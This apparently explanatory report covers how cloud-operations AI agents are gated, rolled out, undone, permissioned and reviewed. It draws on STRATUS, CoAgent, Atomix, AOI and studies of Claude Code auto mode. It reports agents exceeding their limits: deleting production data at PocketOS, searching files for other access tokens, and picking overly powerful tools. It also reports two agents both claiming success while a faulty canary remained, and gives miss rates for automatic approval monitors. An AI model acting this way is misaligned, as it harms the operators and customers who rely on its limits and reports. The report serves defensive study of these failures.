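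The system also escalates less when engineers are busy. As the on-call load rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the share of decisions it escalated fell from 27.8% to 2.8%. This spares the engineers' attention, but the agent would act almost entirely alone during a major outage, when a mistake could do the most damage. The method also works only with a fixed list of 12 repairs and can't choose a number, such as the size of a connection pool.

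### What a gate's approval leaves open

A gate is sound if it blocks every change that would break one of its rules in its model of the system. Bilal and colleagues stress that a sound gate can still allow harm from anything the model omits. Suppose the shop's connection rule leaves out a monthly accounting job that opens 20 connections. The gate correctly approves a total of 190, but the database needs 210 when the job runs on the first of the month. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds weaknesses at every stage. The rules may be wrong, the model of the system may be inaccurate, and blocking unsafe steps one at a time may still leave the whole task unsafe.

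The checker may also have a bug. In October 2021, someone doing routine maintenance at Facebook ran a command meant to measure the capacity of the company's backbone network. According to Facebook (2021), a bug in the tool that should have blocked the command let it through, and the command disconnected all the company's data centres. Operators can look for such bugs by regularly sending the checker known bad changes in a test environment and confirming that it rejects them.

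Even a correct check can become outdated before the change runs, as happened in AWS's DynamoDB outage. Suppose other people change the shop's checkout settings at random times, once every two hours on average. The chance that something changes within *t* minutes of the check is

$$1 - e^{-t/120}$$

That chance is 8% if the change waits ten minutes for approval and 74% after 160 minutes, which is roughly how long Rela takes, including the simulation. If the gate repeats its check one second before the change runs, the chance falls to about 1 in 7,200.

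HashiCorp advises checking the final Terraform plan again just before applying it. Terraform has an option to skip reading the live resources, which saves time but can make the plan wrong, so the gate should create the plan itself and not accept one from the agent. Aether tracks which parts of the live network have changed since a test and repeats only the tests those changes affect.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes signed approvals with an expiry time. Before a deployment, the agent has to collect approvals from the test system, the code review and the security scanner, all tied to that request. An expiry time limits the age of an approval but doesn't prove that nothing has changed since. Kubernetes has a more direct safeguard, which is to give each object a version number. If an update request includes the version number that was checked, Kubernetes rejects the update if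 the object has changed since.

### False alarms and delay

A gate can prolong an outage by blocking a good repair. In the 2021 outage, security measures at Facebook's data centres slowed down the engineers who had come to fix the network. Facebook judged the slower recovery an acceptable tradeoff for better everyday security. During its own outage in October 2025, AWS locked customers out of their support cases for almost three hours because an internal system returned invalid account data. AWS had planned for that system to stop responding, but not for it to return bad data. Operators therefore need to decide in advance what happens when a gate fails. If its gate failed, the shop might block every deletion but let an engineer override the gate for a restart.

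Checks also make mistakes when they lack information. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a check that rejects a valid command because it doesn't recognise an option. A better check can abstain when it can't tell whether a command is valid, which in that example lets the command through. This is reasonable for a command that only searches a file, but a command that changes a database should go to a person if the check abstains. *Look Before You Leap* suggests setting a minimum level of safety for the actions a check allows, then adjusting the check to allow as many correct actions as possible.

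Whether a gate is worth its cost depends on the change. As before, let *p* be the share of proposed changes that would do serious harm and *q* the share of those that the gate misses. Let *L* be the harm from one of them, *f* the share of good changes that the gate wrongly blocks, *D* the cost of each such block, and *s* the delay the gate adds to every change. The gate does more good than harm if

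$$p\,(1-q)\,L > (1-p)\,f\,D + s$$

Suppose one change in 100 is harmful and causes a 24-hour outage. A gate checks each change in eight seconds, catches 90% of harmful changes, and wrongly blocks 10% of good ones, which then wait 30 minutes for an engineer. On average, the gate prevents about 13 minutes of outage per change and adds about 3 minutes of delay. If the worst possible result were a five-minute interruption, the same gate would prevent only about three seconds of interruption per change and wouldn't be worth using. During an outage, a check that takes 140 minutes would add far more delay than the outage time it prevents in either case.

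Operators can do some of the slow checking in advance. In the shop, engineers could work out that the checkout's pool can have up to 40 connections without overloading the database, even when the accounting job is running. At 60 orders a second, the checkout needs only 6. During an incident, the gate would only need to check that the proposed size is between 6 and 40 and that the other services' limits haven't changed.

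## How can the damage from a bad change be limited and undone?

Some harmful changes will pass every check made before they run. An operator can still limit the harm by applying each change to a few customers first, stopping if their service gets worse, and returning the system to its earlier state. These methods work well for settings and software versions, but much less well for lost data, or for payments and emails that have already been sent.

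### Changing one copy first

A staged rollout, also called a canary release, applies a change to a small part of the system first and extends it only if health metrics stay acceptable. Suppose the shop runs four copies of its checkout, and the agent plans to restore the connection pool to 50. It could change one copy and wait. If that copy recovers while the other three stay slow, the agent has good evidence for changing the rest. If the diagnosis is wrong, the change affects only a quarter of customers.

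Some changes have no small first stage. The shop has only one orders database, and deleting it affects everyone at once.

The choice of health measure also matters. The deployment that caused the slow checkout went out in the afternoon, when the shop took 30 orders a second and a pool of 5 connections was enough, so response times would have looked normal at every stage. But the checkout was using about 3 connections at a time, which is 6% of a pool of 50 and 60% of a pool of 5. Comparing the share of connections in use between changed and unchanged copies would have caught the mistake hours before the evening rush.

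### Health checks at Meta

*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the Service Health Checker, which runs such comparisons on every code and configuration change that enters production at Meta. A change usually goes first to a test tier that receives a copy of real traffic, then to a few production machines or a small region, then to larger groups. After each step the system waits for a set period and runs the checks. If a check fails, most deployment systems automatically return the changed machines to the previous version, and others pause and call an engineer.

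Each check has a metric, a passing rule and a list of the stages where it applies. The rule can be a fixed limit, such as an error rate below 1%, or a comparison with machines that haven't received the change. Comparisons work better for slow or traffic-dependent faults, because a busy evening affects both groups equally.

Very small groups give unreliable results. If 1% of the shop's evening customers receive a change, they place about 360 orders in ten minutes. At the normal failure rate of 1%, three or four of those orders would fail even if the change were harmless. A check that stops the rollout at seven failures would miss about 42% of changes that double the failure rate and stop about 7% of harmless ones. Meta therefore lets engineers skip some checks at the smallest stages.

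False alarms were the system's main operating problem, because engineers stop investigating a check that often fires for no reason. Meta began measuring the accuracy of each check and let engineers test a new version of a check against 30 days of past data. Within a year, the false-positive rate fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers reviewed 500 random failures and found that the reported rate was only slightly too low.

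That is a substantial improvement, but a check can have few false alarms and still miss many bad changes. KL and colleagues write that the system prevents a significant number of incidents a year, but they don't give the number or the share of bad changes it misses.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) report that Gandalf, a Microsoft system that can stop rollouts, caught 155 critical failures in eight months of updates to the machines that host Azure customers. They also report that 92.4% of its decisions to stop a rollout were right, and that no bad rollout to these machines caused a high-impact outage in that time.

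### Faults that appear too late

Gandalf looks for faults in the hour after a deployment, when most of the catastrophic ones appear, and separately analyses 30 days of data. One fault took more than 32 hours to appear. A staged rollout limits a fault's reach only if the fault appears before the last stage.

On 29 October 2025 this weakness took down Azure Front Door, the Microsoft service that directs internet traffic to many customers' applications. Each server loaded a new configuration, reported success, and then cleaned up the old one (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025, *Azure Front Door*). A faulty configuration passed every health check and spread worldwide before the clean-up crashed the servers. By then the system had saved the faulty configuration as the "last known good" version, which it uses for automatic rollback.

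Microsoft now makes servers finish all the processing before they report success, so this kind of fault should appear within ten seconds at each stage. It also lengthened the rollout from 5–10 minutes to about 45 minutes. An agent repairing an outage can rarely wait that long, because customers in the last stage remain without service until the rollout reaches them. Short stages make sense for repairs that are easy to reverse, and long stages make sense for planned changes.

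### Limiting the rate of change

A rate limit restricts how many changes an agent can make in a given time. If the shop's agent can restart only one checkout copy every five minutes, it needs at least 15 minutes to restart all four after a wrong diagnosis, and someone may notice the mistake in that time. But a rate limit does not help when a single request is enough to cause the damage, as it was at PocketOS.

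The limit also has to hold when work resumes after a pause. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes an incident on 30 September 2026, when a temporary ban on updates to network gateways expired. Many updates then resumed within a short period, although they were meant to run gradually. The restarting gateways overwhelmed a shared control plane, which an earlier change had already slowed down, and customers in more than 30 regions had trouble managing their networks. Some customers also lost their connections because the system marked restarted gateways as healthy before they had recovered their settings, and then restarted their backups.

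### The no-regression rule in STRATUS

A rollout system normally has a tested earlier version to return to, but an agent repairing a fault starts with a system that is already broken and may try several repairs in a row, each leaving its own unwanted changes. STRATUS, the research agent later tested in SREGym, must undo any repair attempt that leaves the system worse than it was before that attempt. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) call this rule transactional no-regression in *STRATUS*.

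The rule needs a measure of "worse". For a system in state *s*, the severity is

$$\mu(s) = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|$$

where |*A*| is the number of active alerts, |*V*| the number of broken service agreements (promises to customers about speed or availability), and |*L*| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are positive numbers. With weights of 1, 5 and 3, for instance, four alerts, one broken agreement and two unhealthy machines give a severity of 15. A total outage counts as infinite.

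STRATUS divides the work among four agents. Two of them detect and diagnose faults and can only read. A third makes repairs, and a fourth undoes them. The rule rests on three assumptions about these agents:

- **Single writer.** Only one agent at a time may change the system. It holds a lock that keeps the other writer out.
- **Faithful undo.** Undoing an attempt restores exactly the state before it.
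- **Bounded length.** One attempt contains at most 20 commands.

Each attempt is a transaction, a group of steps that the system either keeps or cancels as a whole. The repair agent takes the lock, records the current state and runs its commands. It then compares the severity afterwards with the severity before:

$$\text{commit if } \mu(s_{\text{after}}) \le \mu(s_{\text{before}}), \quad \text{otherwise undo}$$

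In one of the paper's examples, a service is failing with a severity of 15. The agent plans to stop all copies of the service, install a different container image (the packaged program) and start three copies again, but it picks a bad image. Severity rises to 24 during the attempt and reaches 30 by the end. Because this is higher than the starting severity of 15, the undo agent reverses the commands and severity returns to 15. With a good image, severity rises to 22 and then falls to 11, so the agent keeps the change.

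The undo agent works from a stack, a list in which the newest entry comes off first. Each entry holds a command, the object it changed and that object's earlier state. Undoing a change in Kubernetes is fairly simple, because the agent only has to write back the object's old specification.

### The proof

Chen and colleagues prove by induction that severity never rises above its starting value *b* in any state outside a transaction.

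Severity equals *b* at the start, so the claim holds there. If severity is at most *b* before a step, it is also at most *b* afterwards. When an agent only reads, nothing changes. When the repair agent commits a transaction, severity is no higher than before. When it cancels the transaction, faithful undo restores the old state. The single-writer lock ensures that nothing else changes the system in between. The claim therefore holds after every step.

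The proof is valid, but it doesn't guarantee a repair. An agent that undoes every attempt satisfies the rule and leaves the service as broken as before. The induction also works without the limit of 20 commands. The limit keeps each transaction short, but it doesn't cap the damage, because a single command can do any amount. Chen and colleagues chose 20 because the success rates of the agents they tested levelled off after about 15 steps.

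### Does undoing help?

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS with GPT-4o on repair problems from the AIOpsLab and ITBench benchmarks. They also tested a version without undo, in which each new attempt started from the state the last one had left, and a version limited to one attempt.

| Version of STRATUS | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Retries with undo | 69.2% | 50.0% |
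| Retries without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| One attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |

The best competing agents solved 46.2% of the problems in AIOpsLab and 9.2% in ITBench. On AIOpsLab, undo raised the number of problems solved from three to nine. Retrying without undo solved only one more problem than a single attempt, probably because failed repairs had left the system harder to fix.

Undo did not change the success rate on ITBench. In eight of the 18 problems, restarting the affected containers removed the artificial fault, so the agent rarely did anything that needed undoing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarts may not work on real faults that persist, such as a wrong setting. They also note that without undo, side effects that raise no alert can build up, and ITBench mainly checks alerts. The results show that undo can matter a great deal, but with so few problems and such an old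 model, they don't show how often it would in practice.

### What customers see during a transaction

A transaction hides its intermediate states only from other agents. In the bad-image example, customers still experience a severity of 24 and then 30, and they may leave before the severity returns to 15.

The harm adds up over several attempts. Suppose the system spends one minute at severity 24 and one minute at 30 before each undo. Compared with staying at 15, each failed attempt adds 9 + 15 = 24 severity-minutes. STRATUS allows nine retries, so nine failed attempts could come before a success. Together they would add 216 severity-minutes, equal to about 14 more minutes of the original fault, without breaking the rule. More than 80% of the AIOpsLab problems needed at least one retry, and more than 30% needed five or more.

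An operator could set a ceiling on severity and cancel a transaction as soon as it goes over. A ceiling of 20 would have stopped the attempt with the bad image when severity reached 24, but it would also have stopped the successful upgrade, which peaked at 22. Many good repairs briefly make things worse, and nobody knows in advance how much worse is normal. Trying the repair on one copy first reduces this problem, because fewer customers are exposed to the peak.

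A command that never finishes would also keep the system in its hidden state. STRATUS blocks commands that wait for typed input. Without this filter, 10.5% of the commands it issued with GPT-4o would have hung.

### Harm that the score misses

Severity counts alerts, broken agreements and unhealthy machines. If the agent deletes the shop's *reports* database, which nobody uses until the first of the month, severity stays the same, so the agent commits the deletion. Deleting old orders might even speed up the checkout and lower severity.

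The score can also fall only temporarily. Restarting the slow checkout clears the alerts for a while, so the agent commits. The proof also assumes that nothing changes unless an agent changes it, but the shop's queue grows on its own. A good repair that takes three minutes may end with a worse score because the queue kept growing, and the agent would undo it. A useless repair late at night may look successful because fewer customers are ordering.

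Some of these problems have partial remedies. The shop could add invariants to the commit rule, such as requiring that the number of stored orders, excluding new ones, stays the same. It could also measure severity for several minutes under load and keep the undo record after the commit in case the fault returns.

### When others write at the same time

The lock in STRATUS restricts only the system's own two writers, so an engineer, an autoscaler or another company's agent can still make changes while it is held. Chen and colleagues list the lack of support for concurrent writers as a limitation.

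Suppose the agent records the checkout's settings at 8:00 and starts a repair. At 8:02 an engineer shortens a timeout in the same settings. At 8:03 the agent finds that its repair has failed and restores the 8:00 settings, which also erases the engineer's change. Kubernetes will refuse this undo if the request includes the version number from the agent's last edit, but then the failed repair stays in place until someone works out which parts to reverse.

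*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured a subtler conflict on a live Kubernetes system. A bad release had left three services running a faulty image. One agent listed the affected services and began to repair them. Meanwhile, a second agent copied the faulty image from one of those services into a new canary. The first agent had already made its list, so it missed the canary. Both agents reported success, but the faulty image remained in the canary, where customers could encounter it. The two agents never wrote to the same object, so giving each its own objects wouldn't have prevented this.

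CoAgent gives the agents an order of precedence and lets them work at the same time. If one agent changes something that a later agent has already read, CoAgent notifies the later agent, which repairs only the steps that depended on the old value. In this example, the second agent would replace only the canary's image. If two writes happen in the wrong order, CoAgent itself undoes and reapplies them.

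In ten workloads designed to cause conflicts, agents without coordination passed 13% of trials. CoAgent came within 5% of the correctness of running the agents one after another, and was 1.4 times as fast. Conventional locks gave almost no speed-up because each agent held them for minutes while the model was running. Starting over after each conflict was slower than running the agents one after another.

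This kind of partial undo works only if every change goes through CoAgent's tools and the model correctly judges whether a notification matters. An engineer making changes by hand may not use those tools, and one inexpensive model misjudged notifications in 5% of trials.

*Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes coordinating agents and people at the point where all their requests reach the cloud provider. The proposed system, CloudWeaver, locks only the resources that a change affects. One agent could create a server while another works elsewhere in the same network, but nobody could delete the network in the meantime. CloudWeaver is still in development, but if it works as planned, it would extend the single-writer rule to people without making everyone wait for one global lock.

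### Emails, payments and other lasting effects

Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. STRATUS refuses actions that it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it, and it blocks the deletion of a Kubernetes namespace, which can contain a whole application. Chen and colleagues concede that their rules may not catch every destructive action, and that perfect undo remains difficult when a change affects an application's own data or outside systems.

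CoAgent prepares a way to undo an action before the action runs. For example, a tool that deletes a database first saves a copy of the database's structure and contents, because nothing could reconstruct them afterwards. Copying a large database could take longer than an outage allows. CoAgent also discards the copy once the agent's session has committed, so the copy doesn't replace a backup.

When an effect can't be reversed, a second action may compensate for it. If a customer paid twice during the slow checkout, the shop can refund one payment, though the customer still went without the money for some days and the shop may still owe a fee. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns against letting a language model find the compensating action for each tool, as an earlier system does, because the model may invent a wrong one. Engineers can instead write and test a refund procedure in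 advance.

Another approach is to delay such effects until the rest of the task has succeeded. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts effects by whether it can reverse or postpone them. When an agent books a trip, it reserves the hotel and flight immediately, since it can cancel them, but Atomix holds the confirmation email. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the hotel and discards the email. In a test with 1,000 emails, it sent all 500 that should have gone out and none of the 500 that shouldn't have.

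This result depends on correct labels. If a developer marks a payment as reversible by mistake, Atomix will make the payment immediately. Outsiders can also see a reservation before Atomix cancels it, and the cancellation may cost money. Delaying actions doesn't help with much repair work, because the agent has to restart the checkout to learn whether a restart helps.

Before operators approve a change or its reversal, they should know which effects would remain after an undo. *POLAR* (2026) criticises STRATUS because people can inspect its recovery path only after the agent has acted. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a preview that marks the effects an undo won't reverse, so that operators don't expect it to restore everything. For the shop, such a preview might show that the settings will return to their earlier values but that 40 cancellation emails have already gone out.

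### Recoverable deletion

In a recoverable deletion, the provider keeps the data for a fixed time after removing it from use. Railway extended its 48-hour deletion delay to commands sent by programs only after the PocketOS incident, despite an earlier warning. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before that incident, a program's command deleted another customer's volume, and a Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

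The delay has to be longer than the time it takes to notice the loss. If the shop's agent deletes *reports* on the 10th, a 48-hour delay ends on the 12th, but the accountants don't look for the data until the 1st. The shop would need to keep deleted databases for more than a month.

The delay also protects only the kind of object it covers. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked Railway for help after deleting tables inside a database. The volume that held the database still existed, so there was no deleted volume to restore. According to a reply on the forum, Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made or enabled backups.

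### Backups the agent can't reach

A live duplicate of a database copies a deletion within moments, so it can't replace a backup. A backup preserves an earlier state, but only if the same mistake can't destroy it too. At DataTalks.Club, one command removed the database and its automatic backups. The shop should keep backups in a separate account that the agent has no credentials for, and forbid anyone from deleting them before a set date.

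The interval between backups determines how much the shop can lose. At 30 orders a second, an hourly backup can leave up to 108,000 orders unrecoverable. Point-in-time recovery reduces the loss by continuously saving the database's log of changes, so engineers can rebuild the data as it was just before the mistake. Railway offers this for PostgreSQL and stores the log separately from the database.

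Restoring a backup can also cause losses. When a Railway customer restores a backup, Railway keeps the volume that was in use but removes all newer backups. An agent that restores Monday's backup by mistake therefore removes Tuesday's and Wednesday's. Railway waits for the customer to review the change before applying it, though.

### Why a rollback can fail

The saved state may be bad, as it was at Azure Front Door. Microsoft has since made it easier to return to any earlier saved version, which helps if the newest one is faulty. The old software may also be unable to read data the new software wrote, such as orders in the shop's new format.

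A rollback may also take too long. At Azure Front Door, servers had to reload hundreds of thousands of configurations from scratch, which took about four and a half hours. Microsoft's target is now ten minutes. In the gateway incident of September 2026, Azure engineers took almost five hours to identify the change that had slowed the control plane and start reversing it. They reversed it in one region first and checked the result before continuing, since a rollback is itself a change to a live system. Some gateways had recovered hours earlier because, after about 30 minutes without new settings, they automatically returned to a working copy of their settings stored on the gateway, which didn't depend on the overloaded control plane.

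Automatic recovery can also make an outage worse. One day earlier, a surge of traffic had left parts of Microsoft's AI services in Sweden unable to open new connections to their database. The database was healthy, but the services failed their health check and were restarted. Each restart left fewer working copies to handle the traffic, so more of them failed the check. The outage lasted almost six hours, and service began to recover only when engineers changed the health check. An agent with a rule to restart whatever looks unhealthy could cause the same loop, so it should stop and call someone if several restarts in a row don't help.

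Operators can find many of these problems by rehearsing recovery. Once a month, the shop could restore its latest backup to an isolated copy, place test orders, compare the number of stored orders with the payment company's records, and time the process. If backups silently stop working at a random time, the shop will be unprotected for about two weeks on average before a monthly rehearsal reveals the failure, or about half a day with a daily automated rehearsal. The shop should also rehearse with its usual control plane switched off and without the engineer who designed the backups, since either may be unavailable when the backups are needed.

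## What should an agent be permitted to do, and when should a person approve?

Permissions set the outer limit on what an agent can do. If an agent has no means of deleting a shop's orders database, the shop will never have to recover from the agent deleting it. Within that limit, the operator can require a person to approve certain changes, but people who receive many requests approve almost all of them.

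### An account of its own

Under least privilege, each account has only the permissions its task needs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described the principle in 1975 and also said that a system should refuse access unless someone has granted it. Coding agents usually start with broad access instead. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) points out that an installed agent can use the files, passwords and network connections of the person who installed it.

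An operations agent should have its own account. The organization can then restrict the agent without restricting its engineers, see in the logs whether the agent or an engineer made a change, and revoke the agent's access in an emergency while the engineers keep working.

The account doesn't need permanent write access. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends deriving permissions from the task and having a separate service issue a short-lived credential for each operation. When the checkout slows down, that service could issue a credential that expires after 15 minutes and can change only the checkout's production settings. With two such incidents a week, the agent could change the live system for 30 minutes, or 0.3% of the week, whereas the token in the PocketOS incident worked at any time.

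Bilal and colleagues divide an agent's tools into those that read, propose and execute. The shop could give each group its own credential.

| Right | What the credential allows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Query metrics, logs and settings | Stored passwords and customers' details |
| Propose | Submit an edit to the shop's configuration files | Accepting or applying that edit |
| Execute | For 15 minutes, change the checkout's pool size or restart one copy | The database, other services and the agent's own permissions |

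Read access also needs limits, because an agent that can read another account's password can use that account's permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends restricting which tools an agent can see, which values it can enter, how much data comes back to the model, and what authority it can pass to a helper agent.

Narrow permissions sometimes block a good repair, so the same work recommends measuring false denials and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. It also warns that software that derives permissions from a task may misread the task, or that a manipulated request may lead it to grant too much access. The shop therefore needs a fixed limit on permissions that no request can raise.

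### Why full access defeats a written warning

Many engineers let an agent use their accounts and tell it to be careful. Engineers have broad access because emergencies sometimes require it, and the company trusts them to know when to use it. An agent with the same access may not know what the engineers know about the system.

A warning can make the agent less likely to try something harmful, but permissions determine whether the attempt succeeds. Suppose a warning cuts the share of changes in which the agent tries to delete live data from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. At 50 changes a day, the agent will still try about once every 200 days. The attempt will succeed if the agent has an engineer's access, but fail if its credential doesn't allow it to delete data. Warnings may also have less effect than this, since Ji and colleagues found in UnderSpecBench that describing higher stakes barely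 changed how often agents acted.

Agents also tend to use more access than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching files and settings for other access tokens. Giving an agent its own account therefore offers little protection if it runs on an engineer's laptop, where it can find the engineer's credentials. The agent should run on a machine that doesn't hold them.

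*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) suggests asking what effective authority each agent has for a given task. That authority can be broader than the operator believes, as it was with the PocketOS token. An operator can check for this by using the agent's credentials to attempt forbidden operations on a test copy of the system.

### Separating reading from writing in AOI

*AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this separation in a research system for repairing cloud services, which divides the work among four agents. The Observer plans the investigation but can't run commands. The Probe runs read-only commands. The Executor makes changes, using only commands from a fixed list, and can have the Probe check the current state first. The Compressor condenses the Probe's and Executor's output for the Observer.

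Yang and colleagues tested AOI on the 86 tasks of the AIOpsLab benchmark, 13 of which required a repair. For the results in the table, all three systems used the small model GPT-4o-mini and had one attempt per task.

| System | All tasks solved | Repair tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab's reference agent | 14.7% | 7.7% |
| STRATUS | 43.0% | 23.1% |
| AOI | 58.1% | 53.8% |

Yang and colleagues credit AOI's lead to the separation of reading and writing, which they say lets the system explore without risk and prevents repairs before the diagnosis is complete. But they don't report results for AOI without the separation, and AOI also manages its memory differently. STRATUS already restricts its diagnostic agents to reading, so the separation alone is unlikely to explain the lead. The results do show that a system can perform well under these restrictions.

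Restricting an agent's permissions doesn't make up for a model that chooses poor repairs. AOI's best-known result, 66.3% with the open model Qwen3-14B, counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. On average, 38.6% of attempts succeeded. On 63 tasks held back from training, most with new types of fault, AOI solved 14.3% of the repair tasks, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 57.1% with the plain reference agent.

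These figures also count completed tasks, not harm prevented. The Executor could still run a permitted command on the wrong service. A false log line could pass through the Compressor and lead the Observer to order an unnecessary restart.

### What people catch when they approve

The operator can still require approval for changes that the agent's permissions allow. Anthropic found that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In addition, 62% of users had at some point either skipped all permission checks or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands.

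A high approval rate doesn't prove people are careless. If 97 of 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve those 97. To measure attention, researchers have to include requests they know are dangerous.

Anthropic studied how 1,053 paid testers responded to a dangerous permission request during a coding task. The testers didn't know what the study measured. One permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. This decline suggests approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because there are so many. But fatigue doesn't explain why about 83% of testers failed to reject the command when it appeared early.

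The testers had less to lose than engineers responsible for a live shop, since they worked in a test environment on projects that weren't their own. The study therefore provides little evidence about how an engineer would handle one carefully prepared request a week, but it is strong evidence against asking for approval of every command.

Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it, may also play a part. It is a recognised risk in aircraft cockpits and intensive care units. Bilal and colleagues expect junior operators to find it harder to spot a plausible error in an agent's proposal. They found no study designed mainly to follow people working with operations agents over a long period, so nobody knows how strong the effect is in operations work.

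Experienced users often supervise by interrupting the agent rather than approving each action. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* summarises an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code act without approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. The experienced users interrupted in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting can work well when mistakes unfold slowly, but the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone to stop.

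### An automatic approver and its errors

Anthropic's auto mode offers an alternative to constant approval prompts by having a second model review the agent's actions. A quick first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage examines them. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve a bad action. It also doesn't receive the commands' output, which might contain hostile text. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask a person.

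In the tester study, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In other tests, its errors varied widely.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's real cases | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Attempts to leak data, generated by Anthropic | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not measured |
| Independent test with ambiguous operations tasks | 81.0% | 31.9% of those reviewed |

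With only 52 real cases, the first miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

In the independent test, reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) chose tasks that left the target or the risk unclear. They attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's to this difference in tasks. The reviewing model missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions it reviewed. Another 36.8% of all actions that changed something bypassed it because they were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows automatically. With infrastructure as code, such an unreviewed edit can change the live system if a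 tool automatically applies every edit to the shop's Terraform files.

Anthropic has since strengthened auto mode. On attacks designed by the safety company Apollo Research, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

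From version 2.1.283, new Claude Code terminal sessions start in auto mode on every plan unless someone has chosen another setting, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes production changes themselves, and calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

### The hardest work with the least practice

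Automation can also make people worse at the work it leaves them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described operators of industrial plants who monitor an automatic system and have to take over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill and the ability to diagnose the fault, but physical skills deteriorate without use. Inexperienced operators overshoot and correct repeatedly when bringing a process to a new level, which experienced operators can do with few adjustments. People also need time to switch from monitoring to controlling (Human Factors 101, *The Ironies of Automation*, 2020).

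Suppose five engineers share 100 incidents a year, so each handles 20. If an agent resolves the 90 easiest, each engineer handles two a year. The ten that remain will be the hardest, and the agent may already have changed the system while trying to repair it. The engineers will also have less experience to draw on when they decide whether to approve the agent's repairs. Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" describes this loss of skill in industrial process control, and whether it is as severe in software operations is unknown.

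Bilal and colleagues suggest regular manual exercises and training on replays of old incidents. The shop could have an engineer handle every fifth routine incident without the agent, which would give the team 18 more incidents a year to practice on. When the agent hands over an incident, it should list what it has changed, its current explanation, what remains uncertain and a safe next step.

### What a reviewer needs to see

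A reviewer who sees only a command may be unable to judge it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of *make clean*, which runs whatever clean-up steps a project's build file contains. It deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

Wu and colleagues built Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and reports the effects to a reviewing model. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state. They tested it on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command did hidden damage and 102 otherwise identical tasks in which it did none. Without the report, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the reviewing model blocked the necessary command in 61.8% of the harmless ones. With the report, the rate of harm fell to 7.8% and the rate of mistaken blocking to 1.0%.

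In one of Caper's tests, a command for updating a database also deleted three tables. The reviewing model blocked the command after a report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update. Because the reviewer was a language model and the tests covered only coding workspaces, this is indirect evidence about engineers reviewing infrastructure changes. But a person who sees only the command also lacks the information in the report.

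Bilal and colleagues propose giving the reviewer a package with six parts. Suppose the agent tries to restore the checkout's pool to 50 connections. This exceeds the 40-connection limit that the shop's engineers calculated in advance, so the change needs review.

| Part | For the slow checkout |
|---|---|
| Exact change | The checkout's pool in production goes from 5 to 50, and nothing else changes |
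| Preconditions | The pool is still 5, and the monthly accounting job isn't running |
| Completed checks | The three services can use at most 190 of the database's 200 connections |
| Rollout plan | Change one checkout copy, watch it under load for two minutes, then change the other three |
| Rollback trigger | The database refuses a connection, or more than 2% of orders fail |
| Supporting evidence | The record of the afternoon's deployment, and a measurement showing all 5 connections in use |

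The second row could change the decision, because the accounting job would push the total past the database's limit. An engineer who read only "restore the pool to its previous size" would probably approve the change.

Ordinary software should fill in the table from the plan and the measurements, so that the reviewer doesn't depend on the agent's summary. The request should also cover the whole repair, because people seem to think more about a plan than about a single permission. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they receive but only 3% of requests for single permissions, though some of those rejections probably concern style or approach rather than safety.

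### A person or an enforced limit?

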